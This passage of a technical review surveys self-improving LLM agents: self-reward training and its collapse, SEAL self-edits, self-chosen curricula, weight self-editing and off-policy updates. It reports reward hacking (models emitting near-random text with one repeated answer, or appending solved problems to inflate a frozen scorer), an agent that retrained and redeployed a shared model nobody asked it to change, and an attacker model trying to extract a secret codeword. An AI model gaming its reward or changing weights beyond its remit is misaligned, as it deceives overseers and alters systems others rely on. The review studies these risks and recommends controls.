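Training on confidence worked slightly less well than training on correct answers in mathematics, but better in code, which was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence helps because it covers the whole chain of reasoning, not just the result. The trained models began to reason in words before writing code. As with voting, some of the improvement came from fixing basic failures. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, and it is very unlikely to have learned all the necessary mathematics from its own confidence.

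### Judging a whole attempt

An agent usually works through a series of actions, so a failed attempt may still contain progress. SOLO uses a separate judge model to assess this. In *RetroAgent* (2026), the agent reviews its own attempt and estimates how far it got. It earns extra credit only if that estimate beats the best level that earlier groups of attempts reached on the same task, so repeating an old partial success earns nothing extra. However, the threshold never falls, so one inflated estimate could prevent real progress from earning extra credit later.

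*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for 3D virtual worlds that trains on its own attempts. Google's Gemini model scores each attempt against a rubric, which the researchers adjusted until the scores matched human preferences on a small sample. People check Gemini's scoring once, at the start, instead of reviewing every attempt.

### The gap between generating and verifying

All these methods rely on the model being better at recognising good work than at producing it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap and defines it as the rise in average quality when a model's answers are weighted by its own scores. In the example with 15 votes, choosing the majority answer raises accuracy from 60% to 79%, a gap of 19 percentage points. If single attempts are right only 40% of the time, the gap is −19 points, and training on the majority answer makes the model worse.

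A positive gap requires answers that differ and scores that carry some information about their quality. Training can make the answers more alike and the scores less informative. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) cites evidence that a model's ability to solve tasks can outgrow its ability to evaluate the solutions.

The size of the gap depends on the task. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B solved these puzzles and then checked its own solutions with a separate prompt. Its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version of the model, which had not learned to follow instructions, succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. Accuracy on factual questions is probably much harder to improve this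 way, because a model that misremembers a date is likely to accept the same date when it checks.

Researchers disagree about which of these rewards come from outside the model. Gao and colleagues classify a majority vote as external, while He and colleagues classify it as intrinsic. The latter group counts self-checking as external, even though the same model does the checking. For an operator, it matters more whether something other than the model, such as a compiler or a test suite, can show that its judgement is wrong.

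### Collapse in long runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own answers. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the self-reward suddenly jumped. The model had started writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximized the reward because it measured only agreement.

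He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent this. They tuned five self-reward methods on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, varying the batch size, the number of attempts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting ended in decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The methods failed in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which is very easy to predict.

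### More tasks can make collapse more likely

Zuo et al. saw large gains from training on small benchmarks, which seems to conflict with these results. The number of distinct training problems explains much of the difference. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In another test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's original majority answer was almost always wrong. The model learned those wrong answers and still improved on other mathematics tests.

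With a small set of problems, the model can settle on one answer to each. The votes are then unanimous, so every attempt gets the same reward and training stops changing the model. With a large set, it is easier for the model to raise its reward through a habit that affects its answers to every problem.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, describes this process mathematically. Each of N problems has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is

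z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i affects only that problem, while v shifts all of them together, as a general preference for one answer would. The number λ sets how strongly v acts. On average, training changes z_i at the rate

(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩,

where η is the step size, F is the push from one problem's vote and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all the problems. With three votes and a basic policy gradient, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer. The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below.

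If the model leans one way on half the problems and the other way on the rest, their effects cancel and ⟨F⟩ is zero. But sampling noise creates small imbalances, which grow while the model is still unsure of its answers. As N rises, the first term shrinks, so the model settles more slowly on a separate answer for each problem. The second term does not shrink, so the common preference has longer to grow and can lead the model to give the same answer to every problem.

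Ding tested this on a small network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. A bonus for using both answers in equal proportion stopped the model from favouring one overall, but did not preserve its accuracy.

Fresh tasks might therefore hasten collapse rather than prevent it, as Shafayat and colleagues also suspect. This would be a serious problem for deployed agents, which get new tasks every day. The encouraging results on small, fixed sets of questions are weak evidence of how these agents would fare.

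### What delays collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set was enough to decide when to stop.

They also had the original model vote once on every problem and used the stored answers as labels throughout training. This was much more stable than voting again with each new checkpoint, and accuracy was about as high, but the labels never improve.

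A fixed judge is not always safer, though. When Zhao and colleagues measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the policy learned within about 100 steps to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward but ruined its accuracy. This did not happen when the scorer was updated along with the policy. These results are compatible because a stored answer stays the same whatever the policy writes, while a frozen scorer must score new text and may score it too highly.

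Training on easier tasks also helps. Shafayat and colleagues selected these without using correct answers, by keeping the third of DAPO on which the original model's votes agreed most. Training on this third continued for three passes without collapse and reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a related method, which accepts the majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong.

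Outside checks address the cause more directly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers, so a common wrong answer can lose the vote instead of being reinforced every round. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in repeated training on programming tasks, even with a reliable outside pass-or-fail grader. It attributes the fall to long training narrowing the model's solutions to a few brittle patterns.

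### Recognising collapse

The self-reward cannot reveal collapse, since it keeps rising. An operator needs at least one measure that the model does not supply.

| What to watch | Pattern in failing runs | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled tasks kept out of training | Falls while the self-reward rises | The tasks may no longer resemble the agent's work |
| KL divergence from the original model | Jumps suddenly | Useful learning also changes the model |
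| Final answers to unrelated tasks | Become identical | May appear only after accuracy has fallen |
| Length of answers | Grows or shrinks sharply | Answers also get shorter when a model stops rambling |
| The model's grades for its own work | Bunch near the maximum | Better work earns higher grades too |
| Agreement between attempts | Approaches 100% | Also happens in stable runs on a few problems |

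An operator can also estimate the risk with a short trial run. He and colleagues trained seven models by majority vote, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. This took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. He and colleagues describe the trial as needing no labels, but an operator needs some correct answers to measure the accuracy of the rewards.

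## Letting the agent choose its own training data and start its own training

Even when a model grades its own work, people usually decide what it practises on and when training starts. Some systems let the model make some of these decisions, for example by writing its own training examples or picking practice problems from a library. In one experiment, an agent started a training run that nobody had asked for.

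### Writing training data with SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write the material for its own fine-tuning. They call the system SEAL and the material a "self-edit". A self-edit contains training examples, or instructions for making them, and sometimes settings such as the number of passes through the data. The model learns to write useful self-edits in six steps:

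1. The model reads a new input, such as a short factual passage.
2. It writes a self-edit. For a passage, this is a list of implications, including inferences and restatements.
3. A program trains an adapter on the self-edit, which produces a trial model.
4. The trial model takes a test, such as answering questions about the passage without seeing it.
5. The self-edit earns a reward of 1 if it improved the model's performance and 0 if it didn't.
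6. The program discards the trial model, goes back to the original weights and fine-tunes them on the self-edits that earned a reward.

The last step teaches the model to write better self-edits, but it doesn't teach it the passage. In symbols, training maximises the average of

r(SE, τ, θ),

where SE is the self-edit, τ is the test and θ is the model's current weights. The weights affect the reward because a self-edit that helps one checkpoint may do nothing for a later one that already knows the facts. Old rewards therefore go out of date, so Zweiger and colleagues collected new self-edits from the current model in each round. They tried GRPO and PPO, but found the training unstable and chose to imitate the successful self-edits instead.

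"Self-Adapting Language Models" uses "outer loop" for the cycle that rewards self-edits and "inner loop" for fine-tuning on one self-edit. Both loops change the model's weights, unlike the inner loop of an agent working on a task, which doesn't.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage or 200 together.

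| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's implications, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. With 200 passages, most of the improvement came from adding implications of any kind, and learning to write better ones added only 2.8 percentage points. Asking the model for longer self-edits also helped.

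In a second experiment, a smaller model solved grid puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. For each self-edit, the model chose from a set of options, such as rotating or flipping the example grids and changing the learning rate. After SEAL training, 72.5% of self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that a human-designed configuration could solve, so SEAL learned to approximate an existing configuration that scored 100%.

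Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program has to train and test a model to calculate its reward. A round of the SQuAD experiment used 50 passages with five self-edits each, which would take two to three hours if the evaluations ran one after another. Once the model has learned to write self-edits, each new passage needs only one self-edit and one short training run.

Forgetting is a bigger obstacle to using SEAL after release. As the model applied self-edits for a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it didn't collapse. The reward depends only on performance on the newest passage, so it doesn't penalize forgetting earlier ones.

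SEAL training also needs a ready-made test for every input, and a company's new documents rarely come with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write the questions itself while it can still see the document, though its questions might repeat its misreadings.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to try to improve its future version. The procedure could be code that collects data, changes the weights or rewrites the software around the model. SEAL is a narrow case because people decide in advance which template the model fills in and how the result is turned into an update.

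### Choosing practice problems for a target task

A model can also choose its training tasks from an existing library. In *Learning on the Job: Test-Time Curricula for Targeted Reinforcement Learning*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) built a library of about 265,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, each with a verifier. When the model receives a set of target tasks, a selection method called SIFT uses the model's internal representations to pick library tasks that are relevant to the targets but not too similar to one another. The model then trains on this "test-time curriculum" with GRPO.

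The standard curriculum had 1,000 tasks. The model went through it twice, making 16 attempts at each task per pass, for a total of 32,000 graded attempts. The table compares training on this curriculum with training on 1,000 tasks chosen at random. The scores are percentages for Qwen3-8B, and the last column averages all seven benchmarks in the study.

| | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Programming (CodeElo) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Mean of seven |
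|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 23.3 | 13.7 | 49.1 | 31.3 |
| Random tasks | 38.3 | 22.7 | 56.5 | 42.2 |
| Selected tasks | 41.7 | 29.3 | 58.4 | 46.6 |

Practicing on random tasks produced about 70% of the average gain, so access to many tasks with reliable verifiers mattered more than selecting among them. Selection helped most in programming. With another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it did not improve results on the science questions.

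Practice also increased the range of problems the model could solve at all. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose from 40% to 62% on AIME 2025 and from 28% to 43% on CodeElo. If training had only made the model more consistent, these figures would have changed much less.

Each reported score is the highest the model reached on the target tasks during training, after smoothing. A deployed agent couldn't choose when to stop training this way, because it doesn't have the answers to its target tasks. The agent's reward does come from outside the model, unlike in the voting method of Zuo and colleagues, because the library's verifiers grade the practice. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues hope that later agents will find practice tasks on the web or write their own, but those tasks may lack verifiers as good as the library's.

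### Practising on a variant of a difficult request

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, tested a much smaller amount of practice. Their agent had to choose the right software tool for a request and call it correctly. For each request, the method works as follows:

1. The program calculates how probable the model considers each available action, and scales these probabilities so that they add up to one.
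2. It subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. If the difference is above a threshold, the model answers as usual.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the model writes a similar request together with an answer.
4. The program trains a temporary adapter on this one example.
5. The model answers the original request with the adapter, and the program then restores the original weights.

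For example, probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 for the top two actions would probably trigger practice because they differ by only 0.03, while 0.90 and 0.05 probably would not.

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, by 4.3 to 6.1 percentage points and by 5.5 on average. On one, SealTool, the method beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning with 68 times fewer training examples. Acikgoz and colleagues say the method improved accuracy by bringing out knowledge that the model already had but didn't use reliably. The gains on complicated requests, such as long conversations, were larger when a stronger model wrote the practice examples.

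The threshold misses requests that the model gets wrong with confidence. The model also writes the answer to a practice problem much like the one it is unsure about, so it may train on a mistake. Restoring the weights limits the damage to one request, but the agent then keeps nothing it learned for the next one. To avoid training during a request, a developer can put the practice example in the context instead, which Acikgoz and colleagues found to be a fast alternative.

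### Editing the weights without training

In late 2026, researchers began to let models change weights directly, without any training data. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra a small model that tended to get stuck in repetitive reasoning. Astra edited 0.016% of the small model's weights, raising that model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Subbian (2026), in *Weight Coding*, applied a similar idea to the model that retrieves results for Pinterest's image search. In A/B tests, a language-model agent's edits increased the number of items users saved from that model's results by 8.4% to 10.7%.

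In both cases, one model edited another. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and a report on how it had failed at practice problems. The model could write code to inspect and replace weights, read the network's internal states, and compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked any attempt at ordinary training. One tool that the model could use replaces a weight matrix W with

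W − αuuᵀW,

which reduces by a fraction α whatever W contributes in the direction u. If the network's internal states differ in a particular direction when it is repeating itself, for instance, this edit can weaken that difference.

Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit on practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself. In one example, the original model wrote the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, while the edited model answered the question.

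The results are impressive for a model working without gradients, but each session began with the original weights, so they do not yet show that a model's improvements to itself can build on one another. Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model broke its working copy and withdrew its edits. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

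### Training that nobody requested

In all these experiments, the researchers had set up the system so that the model would change weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), from the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that changed weights during routine software maintenance. Irregular ran two copies of an open-weights model on its own system. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

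The application translated plain requests, such as adding a column to a table, into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. The model therefore had not been trained on kelp and initially scored 0% on the test queries. The agent was told that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked to make the system handle their queries correctly, with no mention of training, changing weights or deploying a new model. It had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, the weights and the means of deployment.

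The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the errors. It fine-tuned the model and replaced the checkpoint, which changed both the application and every coding agent started afterwards.

How often agents did this depended on their capabilities and on what was available to them:

- Access to the weights and training tools made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning.
- A clear way to fix the application's own code made them less likely to propose it.
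- Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it.
- Agents were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

The experiment shows that an ordinary request can lead to retraining, but not how often this happens in companies. Retraining was unusually attractive here because the model started with no knowledge of Kelp and all the necessary tools were available. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent was trying to change itself, since fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model a new language and the instructions specified only the result.

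Irregular also showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and that training could remove a refusal the model had learned earlier. Because the roles shared a checkpoint, each change affected every service and agent that used it.

### Permission to train

Irregular's agent decided for itself to retrain, which Behdin and colleagues see as an advantage, but it also changed a model that other people and programs relied on. A developer therefore has to decide who may start training, what data they may use and who may release the result.

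| System | What starts the update | Where the practice material comes from | What happens to the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, after training | A new input | The model writes it | The model keeps them for later inputs |
| Test-time curricula | A set of target tasks | The model's representations guide selection from a fixed library | The model uses them for the target tasks |
| Acikgoz and colleagues | Low confidence in an answer | The model writes one example | The program discards them after the answer |
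| Fan and colleagues | A session that the researchers open | The researchers supply practice problems | The model submits or withdraws them after a test |
| Irregular's agent | The agent's own diagnosis | The agent chooses it | The agent puts them into service |

Irregular recommends controls on whether a task's scope includes changing the model. An instruction like "Fix the application" leaves this unclear, so the developer needs to state whether the agent may change the model. Withholding write access to the weights is more reliable than an instruction because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the task. An agent that only maintains application code doesn't need that access.

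An agent that is allowed to read data should not automatically be allowed to train on it. A maintenance agent may need to read customer records or passwords to find a fault, but it doesn't need to train on them. The developer can instead give the agent an approved set of training data, as Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues did with their library. They also removed tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks. An agent that chooses its data freely might train on its own test questions, which would make the new checkpoint look better than it is.

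Irregular also recommends controls on evaluating and approving the new model, because legitimate training and legitimate deployment can together produce a change that nobody authorised. The failure of the 9-billion-parameter model is a good reason not to let a model approve a change it made. A developer can let an agent train a candidate checkpoint but require a person, or a separate system with its own tests, to approve its release. Using separate checkpoints for the agent and the application also helps, because an approved repair to the application then leaves the agent unchanged.

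## Learning from single attempts and out-of-date data

A live agent usually gets only one attempt at each request, because it can't reset its environment and try again. Each update also makes the agent's earlier data off-policy. Both problems make the standard update rules harder to use after release.

### Replacing the group

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. In a group of one, the average is the attempt's own reward:

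A = r − mean(r) = r − r = 0.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO is the basic policy gradient with the group's mean reward as its baseline. If an agent gets only one attempt per task, that mean is the attempt's own reward, so the advantage is zero whether the attempt succeeds or fails, and the model learns nothing from it. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, since that is zero too. An agent that learns from single attempts therefore needs another baseline.

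The baseline that takes the least compute is a running average of recent rewards. If the average is 0.6, a success (1) has an advantage of 0.4 and a failure (0) has an advantage of −0.6. But the average doesn't account for how hard each request is. An easy request that the agent always handles well gets an advantage of 0.4 every time, even though the agent did no better than usual, and these misleading advantages add noise to the updates.

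Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a separate average v for each task. After an attempt, the advantage is r − v, and the average then moves a fraction η of the way towards the new reward:

v ← v + η(r − v).

If the average v is 0.30 and the agent succeeds, the advantage is 0.70, and with η = 0.1 the average rises to 0.37. When the policy has changed a lot since it last tried the task, η is larger, so old results count for less. On five mathematics benchmarks, this method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points. However, it needs several attempts to set each starting average, and tasks must recur, so it suits a fixed training set better than a stream of new requests.

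A value network can handle tasks it has never seen. It reads what has happened so far and predicts the final reward. If V is its prediction, the basic measure of a step is

δ_t = r_t + V(after the step) − V(before the step).

If a coding agent opens the right file and the predicted chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7, that step gets +0.3, even if a later mistake ruins the attempt. In practice, the advantage also includes a share of the later steps' δ values. A value network therefore helps with credit assignment as well as replacing the group.

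In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with SAO, which makes one attempt per task in each round. Their 30-billion-parameter model used Python to solve competition mathematics problems. It scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 when trained with a value network, but only 79.8% with a running average of the last eight rewards for each task, about the same as before reinforcement learning (80.4%).

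The value network needed careful training. Hou and colleagues pretrained it on a large amount of data, updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The AIME score was 95.0% when they updated the network only once per policy update, and 90.6% when they didn't freeze the attention layers.

In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that without the advance training, their value network's predictions at the start of policy updates were worse than always guessing the average return. On tasks that used a Python tool, the single-attempt method was 6.0 points behind GRPO after 100 steps but 1.4 points ahead after 500. They address the weak start by training on groups of attempts first and switching to single attempts once the value network is accurate enough. A live agent can't start with groups, so its developer would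 have to complete that stage before release to keep the noisy early updates from affecting real users.

A separate value network also takes up memory. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reading the value prediction from the policy model itself, as the difference between its scores for two reserved tokens. In simulated household and shopping tasks, it matched PPO's success rate and used 24.8% less peak GPU memory.

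Self-distillation needs no baseline, because each token's advantage comes from the textual feedback. It can therefore learn from a single attempt, but a person or program has to supply useful feedback.

### Reusing data from an older policy

Live attempts are scarce, so a developer will want to use each one for many updates. The usual correction for old data is the importance ratio, which PPO clips. This ratio is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated.

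Suppose the old policy wrote a token with probability 0.20, and training has raised this to 0.30. In 100 attempts, the old policy would write the token about 20 times and the current policy about 30 times. Giving each of the 20 recorded cases a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 makes them count as 30, which matches the current policy. If PPO clips the ratio at 1.2, the token contributes no gradient in a good attempt, because 1.5 is above the limit.

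In principle, the correct weight for a whole attempt is the product of its token ratios. This product can become extreme even when the policy has barely changed on any single token. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, a 500-token attempt has a weight of 1.01^500 ≈ 145. If every ratio is 0.99, the weight is about 0.007. One attempt could therefore dominate a batch.

Most methods therefore weight each token separately. This keeps the weights manageable but ignores how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the text. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) found that this omission can cause collapse. They used each large batch of data for 1,024 updates, compared with about four in ordinary GRPO. Limiting the token weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 removed so many gradients that learning stalled. Looser limits of 0 and 5 worked well at first but then led to collapse.

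The collapse began with bad attempts containing a token to which the current policy gave almost zero probability. Ignoring only those tokens did not help, but ignoring the tokens after them did, because training had been adjusting continuations of text that the model would no longer write. Tian and colleagues' final method drops these bad attempts entirely. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and was 1.53 times as fast on average.

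Data can be harmful even when it is much less out of date. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared training on data that was one update old with training on data that was eight updates old. The test score stayed near 0.30 with the newer data, but with the older data it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14.

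These results are hard to compare because the number of updates does not show how far the policy has moved. A thousand tiny steps may change it less than eight large ones. Yang and colleagues recommend looking at the ratios instead, and they tighten PPO's limits for the roughly 10% of tokens in each batch whose ratios are furthest from 1. Even then, clipping depends only on the token the model wrote, so the probabilities of other possible tokens can change without triggering it.

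In *Sampler Replay* (2026), small models trained on data up to 63 updates old improved only when the method also reduced the weight of mismatched tokens. Reducing their weight makes the updates smaller, so part of the benefit may come from slower training.

### CLaaS: learning under attack

Fallah and colleagues tested single attempts and data reuse together in June 2026, using their CLaaS service. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow several rules in its system prompt, such as keeping a codeword secret, writing in formal English and refusing requests for code. A second model played a user trying to make the agent break a rule. This attacker could send up to three messages per scenario, and after each one it received the agent's reply and was told whether the attack had succeeded. A program checked every reply against the rules.

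The attacker failed in 54.3% of scenarios with one message but in only 27.2% with three, and this was the starting point for training. The attacker kept adapting as the agent improved.

CLaaS runs two processes at the same time:

1. The agent handles the scenarios one by one. Each reply and its reward go into a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that holds up to 512 examples.
2. Once the buffer contains at least 32 examples, the trainer repeatedly draws 32 at random, updates an adapter and loads it into the running model.
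3. The trainer removes an example when it reaches the maximum replay age, which is the number of updates since its collection.

An update took 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario took 30 to 60, so training on a second GPU caused little delay. The experiment used 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and saved a checkpoint after each group. The table shows the percentage of successful defences, averaged over nine runs. "Unseen" is the average on groups the checkpoint had not yet been trained on. "Forgetting" is how far performance on earlier groups had fallen from its best level by the end.

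| | Final, all scenarios | Unseen | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.2 | – | – |
| Past feedback in context | 24.1 | 28.3 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9 | 37.0 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0 | 37.6 | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 75.2 | 61.2 | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ is a policy gradient method that uses the average of a whole batch as its baseline, while PPO uses a value network. Both score much better on the final test than on unseen scenarios, partly because the final test includes the scenarios they trained on. Self-distillation scores much higher than either on both measures.

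Self-distillation used more information than REINFORCE++ and PPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule. REINFORCE++ and PPO got only a pass or fail result for each reply. The self-distillation teacher received text saying that the user's message was an attack, that system instructions take absolute priority and that the next reply should follow every rule. Much of the improvement may come from training this fixed advice into the weights. That is a legitimate use of self-distillation, but it requires an accurate grader and knowing in advance what advice to give.

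Fallah and colleagues also varied the maximum replay age:

| Maximum age, in updates | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 31.2% | 35.8% | 43.9% | Collapsed |
| Self-distillation | 45.3% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 75.2% |

Reusing data clearly helped REINFORCE++ up to an age of 25. Self-distillation was still improving at 50, the oldest age with a published result, so its limit is unknown. Fallah and colleagues attribute its tolerance of old data to the teacher, whose weights slowly follow the student's. The teacher also recalculates its target probabilities at each update, so old text still gets an up-to-date correction.

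With a higher age limit, the trainer reuses examples more often as well as using older ones. If the buffer holds 64 examples and each update draws 32, an example that stays for 25 updates will be used about 12 times. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, by contrast, each example was used once per batch of data. REINFORCE++ could therefore have collapsed because it trained too often on the same few attempts, because those attempts were old, or both. Very low limits leave the trainer with too few examples to continue, so part of the gain from replay comes from more training.

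### Why weights won in this test

In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, using context worked much better than updating weights, and self-distillation alone did slightly worse than no learning. Several differences between the experiments help explain why the result here was the opposite.

The most important factor is probably what the agent had to learn. A record of earlier work in a code repository contains facts that the agent can reuse, such as where a function is. In CLaaS, each scenario had a new combination of rules, so an old record rarely contained anything the agent could copy. The agent instead needed a general habit of putting the system prompt ahead of the user's demands, which training can strengthen across many situations.

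The attacker also needed to find only one weakness and could collect examples of attacks that worked, while the agent had to follow every rule in every reply. Fallah and colleagues argue that examples in context therefore helped the attacker more than the agent.

The context method was also fairly weak. It had 20,000 tokens for past experience, about a quarter of the space in the other experiment. It stored the attackers' messages and the grader's feedback but not the agent's own replies, so the agent never saw a successful defence, and its context was full of text designed to make it break its rules. A fairer test would include successful replies, or a short lesson like the advice given to the self-distillation teacher.

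The weight updates also had disadvantages, since they were based on a single pass through 100 scenarios. The result is still good evidence that training can work without repeated attempts at the same task. It is much weaker evidence that updating weights is generally better than using context, because it covers one small model and one kind of task.

### Training while the agent works

CLaaS trains asynchronously, so the agent keeps working while the trainer updates the weights. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for a whole batch of attempts to finish. Since some attempts take far longer than others, many processors sit idle. Asynchronous systems such as AReaL and ROLL Flash, both from 2025, were built to avoid this waste. The main reason to train a live agent asynchronously is that users keep sending requests during an update.

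Strictly on-policy training is rare even without asynchronous training. Lambert notes that language model training usually doesn't quite meet the assumptions of the theoretical proofs, because the software doesn't keep the data perfectly up to date. Asynchronous training departs further from those assumptions. In some systems, the model receives new weights in the middle of an attempt, so different policies generate the beginning and the end.

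There is then no single "old policy." Hou and colleagues therefore record each token's probability when the model generates it and use that probability in the importance ratio. They also ignore any token whose ratio is outside a set range, whether the attempt was good or bad. PPO's clipping would keep some of these tokens.

This stricter rule accounts for most of SAO's advantage in mathematics. Ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% on AIME 2025 before collapsing after about 160 steps. Adding the rule raised this to 93.5%, and replacing groups with single attempts and a value network raised it to 97.3%. On real software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, the corresponding switch to single attempts raised the score from 27.0% to 29.8%. Z.ai used SAO to train its open model GLM-5.2, so the method works at large scale, though this training happened before release.

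Another common safeguard is a limit on age. *DORA* (2026) requires

current version − version that produced the data ≤ K,

where K is chosen by the developer. Cursor's Tab team keeps its data fresh by finishing each cycle within two hours.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time an attempt takes to generate from the time it then waits for the trainer. A developer can shorten the wait by training on new data first, but data from a long task will already be old when the task finishes. A strict age limit would therefore discard long tasks most often, and the agent would learn mainly from short ones. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this kind of delay, in which longer answers arrive later, and proposes limiting the weight of old data rather than discarding it. Its method did better than ordinary GRPO on reasoning benchmarks.

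An age limit also discards any attempt whose outcome becomes clear too late. Old rewards also become wrong when users' preferences change. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which a judge model rewarded a cute style, then a theatrical adolescent one, then a classical one. Their method adapted quickly after each change, while a running average of the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly because it still reflected the previous preference. Neither a value network nor an importance ratio can detect when an old reward no longer reflects what users want.

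### When serving and training software disagree

Data can be off-policy even if the weights haven't changed. Companies usually run a model with one program, designed to answer requests quickly, and train it with another. The two programs may add the same numbers in a different order or round them differently, and so give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

For example, if the serving program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.55, the importance ratio starts at 1.1. Yang and colleagues separate the two causes:

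log(total ratio) = change from policy updates + difference between programs.

A developer can measure the second term by running the same checkpoint on the same text in both programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses separate ratios for the two effects.

The differences are usually tiny, but they can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared a standard serving program, vLLM, with a version that matched the training program exactly, keeping everything else the same. With vLLM, the average training reward reached 0.574, then fell to 0.255. With the matching version, it reached 0.753. On separate competition problems, the final scores were 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with the matching version.

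Clipping limits how far an update can go but doesn't correct its direction, which may already be wrong. In a small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the opposite way from what their advantages required with ordinary software, compared with none with matching software.

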